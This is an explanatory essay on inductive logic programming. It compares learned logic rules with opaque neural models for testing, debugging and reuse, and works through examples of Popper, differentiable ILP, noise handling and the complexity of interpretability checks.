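# Learned knowledge written in logic: testing, debugging and reuse compared with opaque models

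## The argument for learning in logic

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which the examples, the learner's prior knowledge and the result of learning are all logic programs. A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. For example, given a list of parents and their children, plus a few pairs of people labelled as grandparent and grandchild, an ILP system might learn the rule that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. Most other machine learning produces numbers. A trained neural network is a long list of weights with no stated meaning, which makes it an opaque model.

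The field dates from 1991, when Stephen Muggleton published its founding paper and its researchers held their first workshop. It grew out of Gordon Plotkin's work on generalisation around 1970 and Ehud Shapiro's 1983 work on inducing programs in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. Readable output was part of the appeal. In *ILP turns 20*, Muggleton, De Raedt and colleagues (2011) call human-interpretable explanations a key goal of the field and say that its applications in the 1990s were mostly meant to produce new, interpretable knowledge.

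In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, the DeepMind researchers Evans and Grefenstette (2017) give three advantages of ILP. The learned program is an explicit symbolic structure that people can inspect, understand and verify. The learner generalises from a handful of examples. Users can also copy and paste the program into the knowledge base before the next training session, because it is declarative and free of side effects (a rule records what holds under which conditions, and running it changes nothing elsewhere). Inspection and reuse depend on the program's written form. Learning from a handful of examples comes from tightly restricting which programs the learner may return, and a learner could do it even if nobody read the result.

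The paper contrasts ILP with the neural systems of the time that learned procedures from examples. Such a network holds its procedure in its weights, and the paper says it is notoriously hard to tell what the network has learned or how far it has generalised beyond the training data. The paper also acknowledges that ILP fails on mislabelled examples and cannot take raw images as input, and its own contribution is a hybrid, a rule learner that trains by gradient descent. A footnote concedes that large learned programs full of machine-made helper predicates are less readable, but maintains that even these are easier to understand than a large array of numbers. That is probably true, but it does not show that such programs are easy to understand.

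### Three claims and what each assumes

The argument contains three claims, about testing, debugging and reuse, and one can be false while the others are true. A program may be easy to test but too long for anyone to read. Someone can also reuse a program that nobody has tested.

To test, or "verify", the rules, a person can derive conclusions from them and compare these with what ought to be true, or can read a rule and see that it goes wrong for a whole class of cases. This assumes that the text on the page is the program that runs, and that somebody knows the intended interpretation (the set of statements that ought to be true), at least for the cases under test. It also assumes that the derivation finishes. Evans and Grefenstette ensure this by restricting their rules to Datalog, a small language in which the derivation always terminates, which full Prolog does not guarantee.

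When verification fails, debugging can start from the proof tree of the wrong conclusion, which records the clauses and facts that led to it. At least one of these must be at fault. If it is a clause, a person can then replace it without changing the rest of the program. Finding the fault this way requires an oracle, someone or something that can judge the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Those steps are hard to judge when they involve a predicate that the learner invented and named `pred1`. The argument also assumes that a repair has only local effects, but editing a clause used in many proofs will change many conclusions.

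Muggleton, De Raedt and colleagues point out that hypotheses and background knowledge share one language, so a user can add what the system has already learned to its background knowledge for the next task. For this to help, the predicate names must keep their meaning in the new task, the rules must be correct (any errors are reused too), and the extra knowledge must help the learner more than it enlarges the search.

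The argument for learning in logic assumes that people can understand the learned rules. *ILP turns 20* says early on that it is usually straightforward to turn a logic program into sentences that a domain expert can follow. Later it asks how many data analysts and domain experts could be expected to understand an ILP system's inputs and outputs, and describes ILP as a connoisseur's choice. The two passages are compatible if the translation into sentences takes a specialist. Assessing a rule also takes subject knowledge. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) reproduces a rule that an ILP system learned in 1992 from pairs of drugs. It ranks drug A above drug B if, among other conditions, B has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5 and the group at its position 3 has a flexibility above 6. A medicinal chemist can dispute this rule, but most other readers can only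 parse it.

### Michie's criteria

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, had already separated these demands in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, give his three criteria as follows:

- A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data.
- A strong learner does this and also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- An ultra-strong learner does both and also teaches the hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than a human who has studied the training data alone.

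By their account, most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion, while the strong criterion still has a role in ILP. The ultra-strong criterion depends on measuring human performance, and Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues were the first to test it in trials with people.

Sources differ on what the strong criterion demands. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) gives a looser version, in which the learner must communicate what it has learned in a form that humans can comprehend. Michie assumed that this form would be symbolic, but the internal model could use any representation. On this version, a neural network could qualify if somebody extracts a readable account of it. However, the account may have low fidelity, meaning that its output often differs from the model's. An ILP system avoids this problem because it prints the same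 hypothesis that it uses.

Comparing the three claims with the criteria shows that only part of the argument depends on a human reader. Running tests, replacing a clause and adding rules to a knowledge base require only that the hypothesis be symbolic, and a computer could do much of this without anyone understanding the rules. Spotting an error by reading the rules also requires people to understand them, which symbolic form alone does not guarantee.

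### The contrast with other machine learning

Cropper and Dumančić summarize the case for ILP by comparing it with statistical machine learning. They call the comparison simplified and base it on a table by Gulwani and colleagues.

| | Statistical machine learning | ILP |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | many | few |
| Data | tables | logic programs |
| Hypotheses | propositional, or functions | first-order or higher-order relations |
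| Explainability | difficult | possible |
| Knowledge transfer | difficult | easy |

"Propositional" here means without variables. A first-order rule has variables, so one rule covers any number of objects and the relations between them.

The table's entry for explainability is "possible". This is more cautious than the claim in the accompanying text that humans can easily read logic programs, and it is the better wording.

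The last row is the most outdated. Cropper and Dumančić support it with the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which could not transfer its skill to other games or even to Go on a slightly different board. Developers now routinely train one large network and adapt it to many tasks, which is knowledge transfer in any ordinary sense. ILP still differs in a narrower way. A user can pick out a single learned clause, read it, and give that clause alone to another learner, whereas a list of weights has no unit that obviously corresponds to a clause.

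### Clauses, entailment and the learning problem

The smallest statement in a logic program is an atom, a predicate applied to one or more terms. In edge(a,b) the predicate is edge, and the atom records that an edge runs from a to b. Lower-case letters such as a and b are constants, which name particular things. Upper-case letters such as X and Y are variables and stand for anything. A clause combines atoms into a rule:

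```
head ← condition 1, condition 2, ..., condition m
```

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and", so the head holds whenever every condition in the body holds. A clause with no conditions is a fact. The order of the conditions does not affect the meaning, although Cropper and Dumančić warn that in Prolog the order of the rules often matters in practice.

A set of clauses entails an atom when the atom must be true if the clauses are true. For programs of this simple kind a mechanical procedure called forward chaining settles the matter. Write C₀ for the set of known facts. At each step, fill in the variables of every clause with constants in all possible ways, and wherever every condition already lies in Cᵢ, add the head:

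```
Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ { heads of filled-in clauses whose conditions all lie in Cᵢ }
```

When a step adds nothing new, the set is complete, and the program entails exactly the atoms in it. Backward chaining reaches the same answers by starting with the atom in question, looking for a clause whose head matches, and trying to prove each condition in turn. ILP usually also uses the closed-world assumption, under which anything the program does not entail counts as false.

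Learning runs this process in reverse. The learner receives background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples (atoms that should be true) and a set E⁻ of negative examples (atoms that should be false). It must find a hypothesis H, a set of clauses, such that

```
B ∪ H ⊨ e   for every e in E⁺
B ∪ H ⊭ e   for every e in E⁻
```

where ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". This is the strict definition, which Evans and Grefenstette use for standard ILP. Cropper and Dumančić give a softer one, in which H should entail as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

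### A worked example

One example is a graph with three nodes, a, b and c, and two one-way edges. The task is to learn when one node is connected to another, meaning that a path along the edges leads from the first to the second.

```
Background:  edge(a,b)        edge(b,c)
Positive:    connected(a,b)   connected(b,c)   connected(a,c)
Negative:    connected(b,a)   connected(c,b)   connected(c,a)
```

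Suppose that the learner returns two clauses:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y)
```

In English, the first clause is "X is connected to Y if there is an edge from X to Y". The second is "X is connected to Y if there is an edge from X to some Z and an edge from that Z to Y". We write "some Z" because Z appears only in the body, so any node that satisfies both conditions is enough.

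Forward chaining starts from the two edges. The first clause gives connected(a,b) with X = a and Y = b, and connected(b,c) with X = b and Y = c. The second clause applies where one edge ends and another begins. This happens only at b, so X = a, Z = b and Y = c give connected(a,c). The next step adds nothing, because connected appears in neither clause's body. The program entails all three positive examples and none of the negative ones, so it is a solution in the strict sense.

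The two rules are also wrong, and anyone who reads their bodies can see why. The intended relation covers paths of every length, but one body contains a single edge and the other contains two. Neither rule can use a conclusion that has already been derived, so in any graph the rules miss every destination whose shortest path has three or more edges.

The learner could not have detected this problem from its data. Evans and Grefenstette define the same relation with the same first clause, but their second clause calls `connected` again in its own body, so it follows a path of any length. That program also fits the six examples and has the same number of conditions, so a preference for shorter programs does not separate the two. Their training data for this task included a positive example with a path of three edges, on which the two clauses above would have failed. The longest path in the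 data here has two edges.

The strict definition has another weakness, which shows up if someone mislabels connected(b,a) as a positive. The two clauses no longer fit, and neither does the correct program. A learner that insists on a perfect score might add a third clause:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(Y,X), edge(X,Z)
```

In English, the clause means that X is connected to Y if an edge runs backwards from Y to X and another edge leaves X. With these facts it yields connected(b,a) and no other new atom, so it repairs the score, but it is nonsense. A reader would at least have a chance of noticing the mistake.

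### What a neural network would return

Cropper and Dumančić describe the output of a neural network learner as a table of numbers. For these six pairs the table can be very small. Give the network six inputs, three that mark which node comes first in the pair and three that mark which comes second, and let it add up the weights of the two active inputs. A positive total means "connected". These weights work:

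| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First node | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second node | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The pair (a,c) scores 2, while (a,b) and (b,c) score 1 each. The reversed pairs score −2, −1 and −1. All six answers are correct. Actual training would produce untidy decimals, but the principle would be the same.

With a little patience, a reader can see that this table puts the nodes in the order a, b, c and checks whether the first node in the question comes before the second. It contains nothing about edges and has no input for a fourth node. Larger networks are harder to read. Adding a hidden layer of just four units brings the count to 33 numbers, and the ordering, if the network still uses one, is no longer easy to see. A fairer comparison would be with a network that also takes the edges as input, so that it could answer questions about new graphs. Its procedure for following paths would be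 somewhere in the weights, and the usual way to find out how long a path it can follow would be to test it on longer and longer paths, whereas counting the conditions was enough for the two clauses.

Evans and Grefenstette ran a similar experiment, in which the task was to judge from two images of handwritten digits whether the left number was less than the right. They withheld some pairs of numbers from training. A simple network solved the task reliably when trained on every pair, but its performance fell as they withheld more. Training on 2 < 3 and 3 < 4, for example, gave it no basis for comparing 2 with 4 if that pair was withheld. Their rule learner still performed reasonably well with 70% of the pairs missing, although some training runs failed. The comparison somewhat favours the rule learner, because its background knowledge included the successor relation, which lists the number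 that follows each number, while the network had to learn the order of the digits from the pairs alone.

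## How a learner produces rules

An ILP system chooses its hypothesis from all the programs it could write with the available predicates. This hypothesis space is infinite unless someone restricts it. The system can search it by treating each program as right or wrong and using every failure to rule out other programs. It can also give every candidate clause a numerical weight and adjust the weights by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The three-node graph is small enough to follow both methods by hand.

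### Popper's loop

The system Popper works by exclusion. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. It repeats three stages:

- **Generate.** A constraint solver produces a program that satisfies every constraint collected so far. It tries short programs first, counting the atoms in heads and bodies.
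- **Test.** Prolog runs the program against the positive and negative examples.
- **Constrain.** If the program fails, Popper adds constraints that exclude other programs bound to fail in the same way.

The third stage depends on comparing programs by generality. Adding a condition to a clause can only remove conclusions, so the result is a specialisation of the original program. Adding a clause or dropping a condition can only add conclusions, so the result is a generalisation. Popper detects both from the text of the programs, without running them. It treats one clause as at least as general as another if some replacement of the first clause's variables makes all its atoms appear in the second.

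On the graph with edges from a to b and from b to c, Popper might start with this program:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
```

This clause entails connected(a,b) and connected(b,c) but not connected(a,c), so it is too specific. Every specialisation of it will also miss connected(a,c), so Popper excludes them all, including the version with the extra condition edge(Y,Z). Popper can still try programs that keep the clause and add a second one.

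A different candidate fails in the opposite direction:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(Z,Y)
```

This clause makes every node connected to Y if some edge enters Y. It entails all three positive examples, but also the negative example connected(c,b). Every generalisation also entails connected(c,b), so Popper can discard any program containing this clause. It keeps the specialisations, one of which has the body edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y) that the two-clause hypothesis needs.

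The second candidate is slightly simplified, since the actual system does not generate clauses in which a variable such as X appears in the head but not in the body. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) points out that such malformed fragments can rule out many candidates because they are so short, and extends Popper to use them by tracing a failure to part of a program.

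Cropper and Morel illustrate how learning from failures reduces testing, using eight candidate programs for finding the last element of a list. The first program tested fails, which rules out two other candidates, and the second failure rules out two more. The third program tested, which reverses the list and takes its first element, is correct. Two of their experiments had roughly 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ possible rules, too many to test individually.

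### Several programs fit the same examples

Suppose that the user allows at most three variables in a clause. No program with fewer than five atoms then fits the six examples, and four programs with five atoms do. All four contain the clause connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y). They differ in the second clause:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← connected(X,Z), edge(Z,Y)
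connected(X,Y) ← connected(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

The first of these is the two-edge program from the earlier example. The other three are recursive, meaning they use the predicate they define, and they follow paths of any length. With the second program, for example, forward chaining derives connected(b,c), then combines it with edge(a,b) to derive connected(a,c). Popper guarantees a shortest solution, but these four tie for shortest, so it returns whichever one the solver produces first. The user sees only that program, with no sign that there were others.

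Allowing a fourth variable makes things worse:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(W,Y)
```

In English, X is connected to Y if some edge leaves X and some edge enters Y, even if the two edges are unrelated. This clause also fits all six examples, and it has only three atoms, so any learner that prefers shorter programs would choose it over the correct ones.

Adding an edge from c to d and the positive example connected(a,d) would remove both wrong answers, but somebody has to think of adding this data. The two-edge program would not entail the new example, and the four-variable clause would entail the negative example connected(c,b), because an edge would now leave c.

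### Differentiable ILP

Evans and Grefenstette's hybrid, differentiable ILP, does not discard candidates. In an appendix they work through nearly the same task, with four nodes in a row. The user supplies two rule templates. The first allows no extra variables and no recursion, and yields 8 clauses. The second allows one extra variable and requires recursion, and yields 58. A definition takes one clause from each list, which makes 464 possible pairs. Each pair i has a weight wᵢ, and the system converts the weights into probabilities:

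```
probability of pair i = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)
```

The system next makes forward chaining continuous. Every atom has a value between 0 and 1. Known facts start at 1 and everything else at 0. To evaluate a clause body, the system multiplies the values of its two conditions, taking the highest product if several choices of Z work. It takes the higher result of the two clauses in each pair, then averages these results over all pairs, weighted by the pairs' probabilities. Finally, it combines an atom's old value x with the newly derived value y as x + y − xy, which never exceeds 1.

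Suppose that training has so far given probability 0.8 to a correct pair, made up of the edge clause and connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y). The remaining 0.2 belongs to a pair with the same first clause and this second one:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,X), connected(Y,X)
```

This clause applies only to a node with an edge to itself. The example graph has no such node, so the clause derives nothing. After one step, both pairs have derived connected(a,b) and connected(b,c), each with value 1. In the second step, only the correct pair derives connected(a,c), with value 0.8. The third step derives it again and raises its value to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.96.

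Training compares these values with the labels, using a loss of −log(value) for a positive example and −log(1 − value) for a negative one. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce this loss. After 6,000 training steps, Evans and Grefenstette read off every clause whose probability exceeds 0.1, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

Evans and Grefenstette tried their method on 20 small tasks with clean data, and it solved all of them, though not on every run. From 200 random starting points, it learned connectedness every time but a rule for divisibility by three only 10% of the time. They therefore train many times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. Metagol, a symbolic system, solved 17 of the tasks within the same 24-hour limit. Connectedness was one of its three failures. It went into an infinite loop because its recursive rule shape interacted with a cycle in the data.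 They warn that the comparison is uneven, since the two systems need different kinds of template.

The method should have an advantage on mislabelled data, because one wrong label raises the loss but doesn't rule out the correct program. To test this, Evans and Grefenstette gave a share of the examples the wrong label and kept those labels throughout training. They report reasonable performance with up to 20% of examples mislabelled.

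| Share mislabelled | Predecessor | Less than | List member | Son | Connectedness | Undirected edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.007 |

The figures are mean squared errors on new data, and a model that always output 0.5 would score 0.25. Four tasks have zero error at 10%, and none do at 20%. Evans and Grefenstette count five at 10%, presumably including connectedness. The claim holds up well for three of the six tasks, but "reasonable" seems too strong for "son".

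Memory is the main cost. With |P| predicates, |C| constants and T steps of forward chaining, the number of stored values is roughly

```
n × (2T + 3|C|) × (number of clause pairs),   where n ≤ |P| × |C|² + 1
```

For four nodes, two predicates and three steps, this comes to about 276,000 values. With 100 nodes and the same templates, it comes to about 2.8 billion, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. Evans and Grefenstette first tried giving each clause its own weight, which would need 66 weights here instead of 464, but that design got stuck on the harder tasks.

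Evans and Grefenstette limit predicates to two arguments to keep the number of possible atoms manageable. With 100 constants, a two-argument predicate has 10,000 possible atoms, while a three-argument one has a million. The drug-design rule quoted earlier relies on a predicate with four arguments, the drug and the chemical group at each of three positions, so their system could not use that background knowledge as written. They also did not test the system on the larger standard ILP datasets.

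### From weights to definite clauses

Unlike a symbolic learner, differentiable ILP trains a weighted mixture of clauses and then prints rules that approximate it. The approximation is very close if nearly all the probability is on one pair of clauses. Evans and Grefenstette found that this was the case on clean data unless training got stuck.

When the probability is spread out, the printed program can match the model poorly. In the example above, the clause with edge(X,X) has probability 0.2, so it passes the threshold and appears in the program. On a new graph with an edge from a to b and an edge from b to itself, the printed program derives connected(b,a), which is false. After three steps, the weighted model gives connected(b,a) a value of about 0.49, so it answers correctly with a cut-off of 0.5. A fourth step would raise the value to 0.79 and make the model wrong too. The model's answers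 depend on the weights and the number of steps, which the printed clauses omit.

A higher threshold would remove the bad clause here, but thresholds can also remove too much. If training spreads the probability evenly over a dozen interchangeable clauses, each gets about 0.08 and the printed program contains none of them.

Evans and Grefenstette calculated the test errors in the table by running the model with its learned weights, not by running the extracted clauses. These errors show that the weighted model tolerates wrong labels, but they don't show how well the extracted clauses do.

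This problem persists in later work. *GLIDR* (2025), which describes a later differentiable rule learner, notes that some earlier methods score a conclusion by counting paths through a graph and blending several lines of reasoning, which makes it hard to extract rules that match the model's behaviour. It tests different extraction methods and finds that none works best for all rules. One extracted rule for "niece" seems to be a compromise between the rule for an uncle's niece and the rule for an aunt's niece, but a reader could easily mistake it for a single, slightly odd definition.

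### Language bias

A learner's language bias is the set of restrictions on the rules it can produce. Cropper and Dumančić consider these restrictions necessary for efficient learning and call choosing them a major challenge. The information users must supply varies by system. For example, users of ILASP, which learns answer set programs (a kind of logic program suited to rules with exceptions), write detailed declarations for each predicate.

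| Form of bias | Example system | What the user specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate declarations | Popper | which predicates may appear in heads and in bodies |
| Mode declarations | ILASP | also how often a predicate may appear and the types of its arguments |
| Metarules | Metagol | the exact shape of a clause, including where each variable goes |
| Rule templates | Differentiable ILP | the number of extra variables and whether a body may use learned predicates |

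Restricting the form of rules can prevent a learner from finding the right answer. The survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes a metarule called "chain", which allows only clauses of the form P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B). A learner with only this metarule and the edge predicate cannot derive connected(a,b) from a single edge between a and b, because every derivation needs at least two edges. Without recursion, a learner needs a separate clause for each path length, however many examples it receives.

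Missing predicates have the same effect. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) uses ILASP to learn rules from Italian criminal judgments. In one illustration, the declarations allow "damage" in the head and at most one use of "slap" in the body, with two different people and no negation. From suitable examples, the learner can learn that the offender is the person who slaps and the victim is the person slapped. It cannot learn a rule about pushing, because it has no predicate for pushing, or a rule with an "unless", because negation is not allowed. The paper's hand-written rule for theft by snatching has such an exception, since the charge becomes robbery if the snatching involved violence against the person.

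Restrictions can also supply much of the answer. The second template in Evans and Grefenstette's path example requires recursion, which rules out the two-edge program, the most obvious wrong answer. A successful run shows that the system can choose well among 464 pairs, but the user had already excluded that program. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of existing ILP systems, including their own. They tried generating templates automatically, from the simplest upwards, and running them all on a large cluster. This avoided the manual work but took an enormous amount of computation.

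Differentiable ILP also does not allow constants in its clauses, so it cannot memorise that a connects to c and has to find a rule about nodes in general. For the same reason, it cannot learn an exception for a single node unless the user supplies a predicate that is true only of that node.

Predicate invention only partly reduces a learner's dependence on supplied predicates. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues find that most systems that can invent predicates still need guidance, such as metarules or the number and types of a new predicate's arguments. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) describes a learner for data that has no predicates. The learner groups similar pieces of a sequence into clusters and writes rules about the clusters, so nobody has to label the pieces first. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of other rule-based models.

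### Noise

The 2020 version of Popper could not handle wrong labels because they could make its loop permanently exclude the correct program. If connected(b,a) is mislabelled as positive, as in the earlier example, Popper rejects the correct program as too specific.

*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) explains that Progol, an ILP system from the 1990s, could tolerate noise because it let users set how many negative examples the learned rules might cover. Evans and Grefenstette's description of ILP as intolerant of noise therefore fits the strict definition of the problem better than the field as a whole. Wahlig's own system, a master's project, modifies Popper to exclude fewer programs after a failure and to weigh accuracy against length. His experiments suggest that it handles noise better than Popper but runs more slowly.

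Newer systems replace the pass-or-fail test with a score. MaxSynth (2024) minimises the number of atoms in the program plus the number of training errors. On the graph with the false label, the nonsense clause that fits connected(b,a) would add three atoms and remove only one error, so MaxSynth leaves it out.

The same arithmetic means the learner needs more examples before it accepts a correct program. On the six clean examples, where a lower score is better, a correct recursive program scores 5. The single edge clause scores 3 (two atoms plus one error), and returning no rules also scores 3. The recursive program beats the edge clause only when the data contain more than three positive examples with paths of at least two edges.

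Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, measure this trade-off more finely. They ask how many bits it would take to send somebody the program and then the examples, given the program:

```
total length = −log₂ P(program) − log₂ P(examples | program)
```

In one worked example, the target predicate holds for 2 and 5 but not for 3. The candidate rule is that it holds for primes, which is wrong for 3. Four of the 16 background facts are about primes, so naming that predicate takes −log₂(4/16) = 2 bits. A predicate with more facts would take fewer bits, which favours general rules. Describing the whole hypothesis, including its expected error rates, takes 12.1 bits. Describing the examples, including the error, takes another 5.4 bits, for a total of 17.5. The learner prefers a competing program if its total is lower.

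Sharma and colleagues report higher accuracy than with MaxSynth's cost function when examples are few or unbalanced, including when all are positive. On noisy data, the two perform about equally. Their method learns only non-recursive programs, so it cannot learn the correct definition of a path, which is recursive.

Another option is to attach a penalty to each example, which the learner incurs if its hypothesis fails to cover that example. ILASP and the related system FastLAS2, which *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) applies to weather reports, both work this way. Users can give larger penalties to examples whose labels they trust more, but someone has to choose the values.

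Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026), in *ANDRE*, argue that symbolic and hybrid systems still struggle to scale to noisy and probabilistic data. Their differentiable learner does not use rule templates, and they report that it reliably recovers the correct rules under uncertainty, with predictions at least competitive with those of other systems. If these results hold outside their own experiments, the system would address two of the main weaknesses of Evans and Grefenstette's design.

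### Scale

The size of problem a symbolic learner can handle depends heavily on whether it must list every possible rule in advance. One version of ILASP does this, and Cropper and Morel report that it struggles with rules with many conditions. Popper instead builds programs only as needed.

Recent work tries to stop learners from considering useless rules. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) does this by removing them before the search begins, and *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) also aims to have the learner skip them.

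In the graph example, six of the eight clauses from Evans and Grefenstette's first template can never fire. Five require a node with an edge to itself and one requires edges in both directions between two nodes, and the example graph has neither. Under the remaining two clauses, X is connected to Y if an edge runs from X to Y, or if one runs from Y to X. Removing the other six is safe for this graph, but a graph with loops might need them, so the shortcut's reliability depends on the background facts.

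## Testing learned rules

The usual way to test a learned model is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count how many the model gets right. This works for both neural networks and logic programs because it uses only the model's answers. It estimates how often the model will be wrong on similar data, but reveals little about cases that nobody collected. If every held-out pair comes from a graph whose paths have at most two edges, the two-edge program for connectedness gets a perfect score.

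Written rules also let a tester run a query with an unknown value, list everything the rules entail, check a general property, or compare two hypotheses.

### Open questions and complete lists

The learner in the graph example was trained only on complete pairs, such as connected(a,c), but its rules also answer the query connected(a,Y), which returns every node reachable from a. Backward chaining tries the single-edge clause, finds an edge from a to b, and returns Y = b. It then tries the two-edge clause, goes from a through b to c, and returns Y = c. The same clauses answer connected(X,c), which returns every node with a path to c.

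A network that scores pairs can produce the same lists by scoring every candidate. In a graph with 10,000 nodes, finding everything connected to node a takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas backward chaining follows only the edges that lead out from a. Trying every candidate is impossible when the inputs are images or continuous measurements.

Forward chaining lists all the consequences of a set of rules, including some that nobody thought to label. Evans and Grefenstette run the correct recursive program on a graph whose edges form a loop, from a to b to c and back to a. The program derives all nine pairs, including connected(a,a). None of the six labelled examples pairs a node with itself, so anyone reading the list has to decide whether a node should count as connected to itself. The rules may be fine, but the intended interpretation didn't cover this case.

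### Checking a property without labels

Connectedness ought to be transitive: if X is connected to Y and Y to Z, then X is connected to Z. A tester can write a clause that detects violations:

```
violation(X,Y,Z) ← connected(X,Y), connected(Y,Z), not connected(X,Z)
```

Here "not" holds when the program does not entail the atom. On the original three-node graph, the two-edge program passes. Now add edge(c,d). Forward chaining gives:

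```
connected(a,b)   connected(b,c)   connected(c,d)
connected(a,c)   connected(b,d)
```

The program derives connected(a,c) and connected(c,d) but not connected(a,d), so the check reports violation(a,c,d). It also reports violation(a,b,d), because the program also derives connected(b,d). The tester didn't need a label for connected(a,d), but did have to know that the relation should be transitive and supply a graph on which the program fails. Finding the clause responsible for the error is a separate task.

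A computer could find such a graph by trying all the small ones. Three nodes allow nine possible edges, counting edges from a node to itself, and therefore 2⁹ = 512 graphs. One of them is the loop, where the two-edge program derives connected(a,b) and connected(b,a) but not connected(a,a). A tester could run the same search on a neural network that takes the edges as input. The search would need 4,608 queries, nine for each graph, which is trivial for a computer.

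The difference matters more when the tester wants an answer that holds for graphs of every size. A short argument is enough for the recursive program. The program connects two nodes exactly when a path leads from one to the other, and two paths joined end to end make another path, so if it connects A to B and B to C, it also connects A to C. To make a similar argument about a network, someone would first have to work out what procedure its weights carry out.

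### Comparing two hypotheses

Several programs tied for shortest on the six examples. A tester can tell them apart on a given graph by running each one and comparing their output lists. With the edge from c to d added, the two-edge program and the recursive ones differ only on connected(a,d). The tester can ask a domain expert whether a is connected to d, and the answer rules out either the two-edge program or the recursive ones.

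A tester can sometimes compare two programs on all graphs at once. To show that program B derives everything program A derives, the tester replaces the variables in each clause of A with new constants, treats the clause's conditions as facts, and runs B on them. If B derives the head of every clause, it covers A. For the two-edge clause, the facts are edge(x,z) and edge(z,y). The usual recursive program derives connected(z,y) from these and then connected(x,y), so it covers the clause on every graph.

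This test can miss a real agreement. Two of the tied programs differ only in where they put the recursive condition:

```
Edge first:  connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
Edge last:   connected(X,Y) ← connected(X,Z), edge(Z,Y)
```

Two recursive clauses can each define when x is connected to y. The edge-first clause requires edge(x,z) and connected(z,y), while the edge-last clause requires connected(x,z) and edge(z,y). Either clause finds every path when combined with the single-edge clause, which derives connected(x,y) from edge(x,y). But if a tester gives the edge-first program the conditions of the edge-last clause as facts, it cannot derive connected(x,y), because no edge leaves x. A person can see that the two programs agree by thinking about paths, but no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recursive programs, whether the two agree.

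### Which checks always finish

A question is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer. Entailment from a finite set of facts is decidable for definite clauses without function symbols, such as Datalog rules. With p predicates of at most k arguments and n constants, there are at most p × nᵏ atoms to derive, so forward chaining always stops.

Function symbols remove this guarantee. From a constant c and a function f, we can build infinitely many terms, such as f(c) and f(f(c)). The clause reachable(f(X)) ← reachable(X) then adds a new atom at every step, and entailment is no longer decidable in general.

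| Check on function-free definite clauses | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| What follows from a given finite set of facts | yes |
| Whether a property such as transitivity holds for those facts | yes |
| Whether two programs agree on those facts | yes |
| Whether two non-recursive programs agree on every set of facts | yes |
| Whether two recursive programs agree on every set of facts | not in general |

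A particular tool can still fail to answer a decidable question. Prolog tries the conditions of a clause from left to right, so the edge-last program can call itself forever on a small graph where forward chaining would finish in a few steps.

### The cost of exact answers

Many exact questions about neural networks are decidable too, so the comparison depends largely on how much computation the answers take. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) analysed this for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A decision diagram is a flowchart of questions about the inputs, and decision trees are a special case. The paper uses diagrams that test each input at most once on any path. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer network stacks many such sums.

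| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can some set of at most k inputs settle the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

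"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the other entries, every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ problems are harder than NP problems. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

Barceló and colleagues illustrate the second question with a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If those two facts guarantee rejection regardless of the paper's other features, they are a sufficient reason for the decision.

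A program can quickly find the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse a decision tree's answer. For each leaf with the opposite answer, it counts the changes needed to reach that leaf, then takes the smallest count. The tree's size limits the number of leaves it has to check. A neural network has no such list of paths, since each input can affect many sums at once.

The results support the usual belief that trees are easier to examine than networks, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision diagram, and it is easier for a perceptron. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. They study explanations of single decisions, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's overall decision logic.

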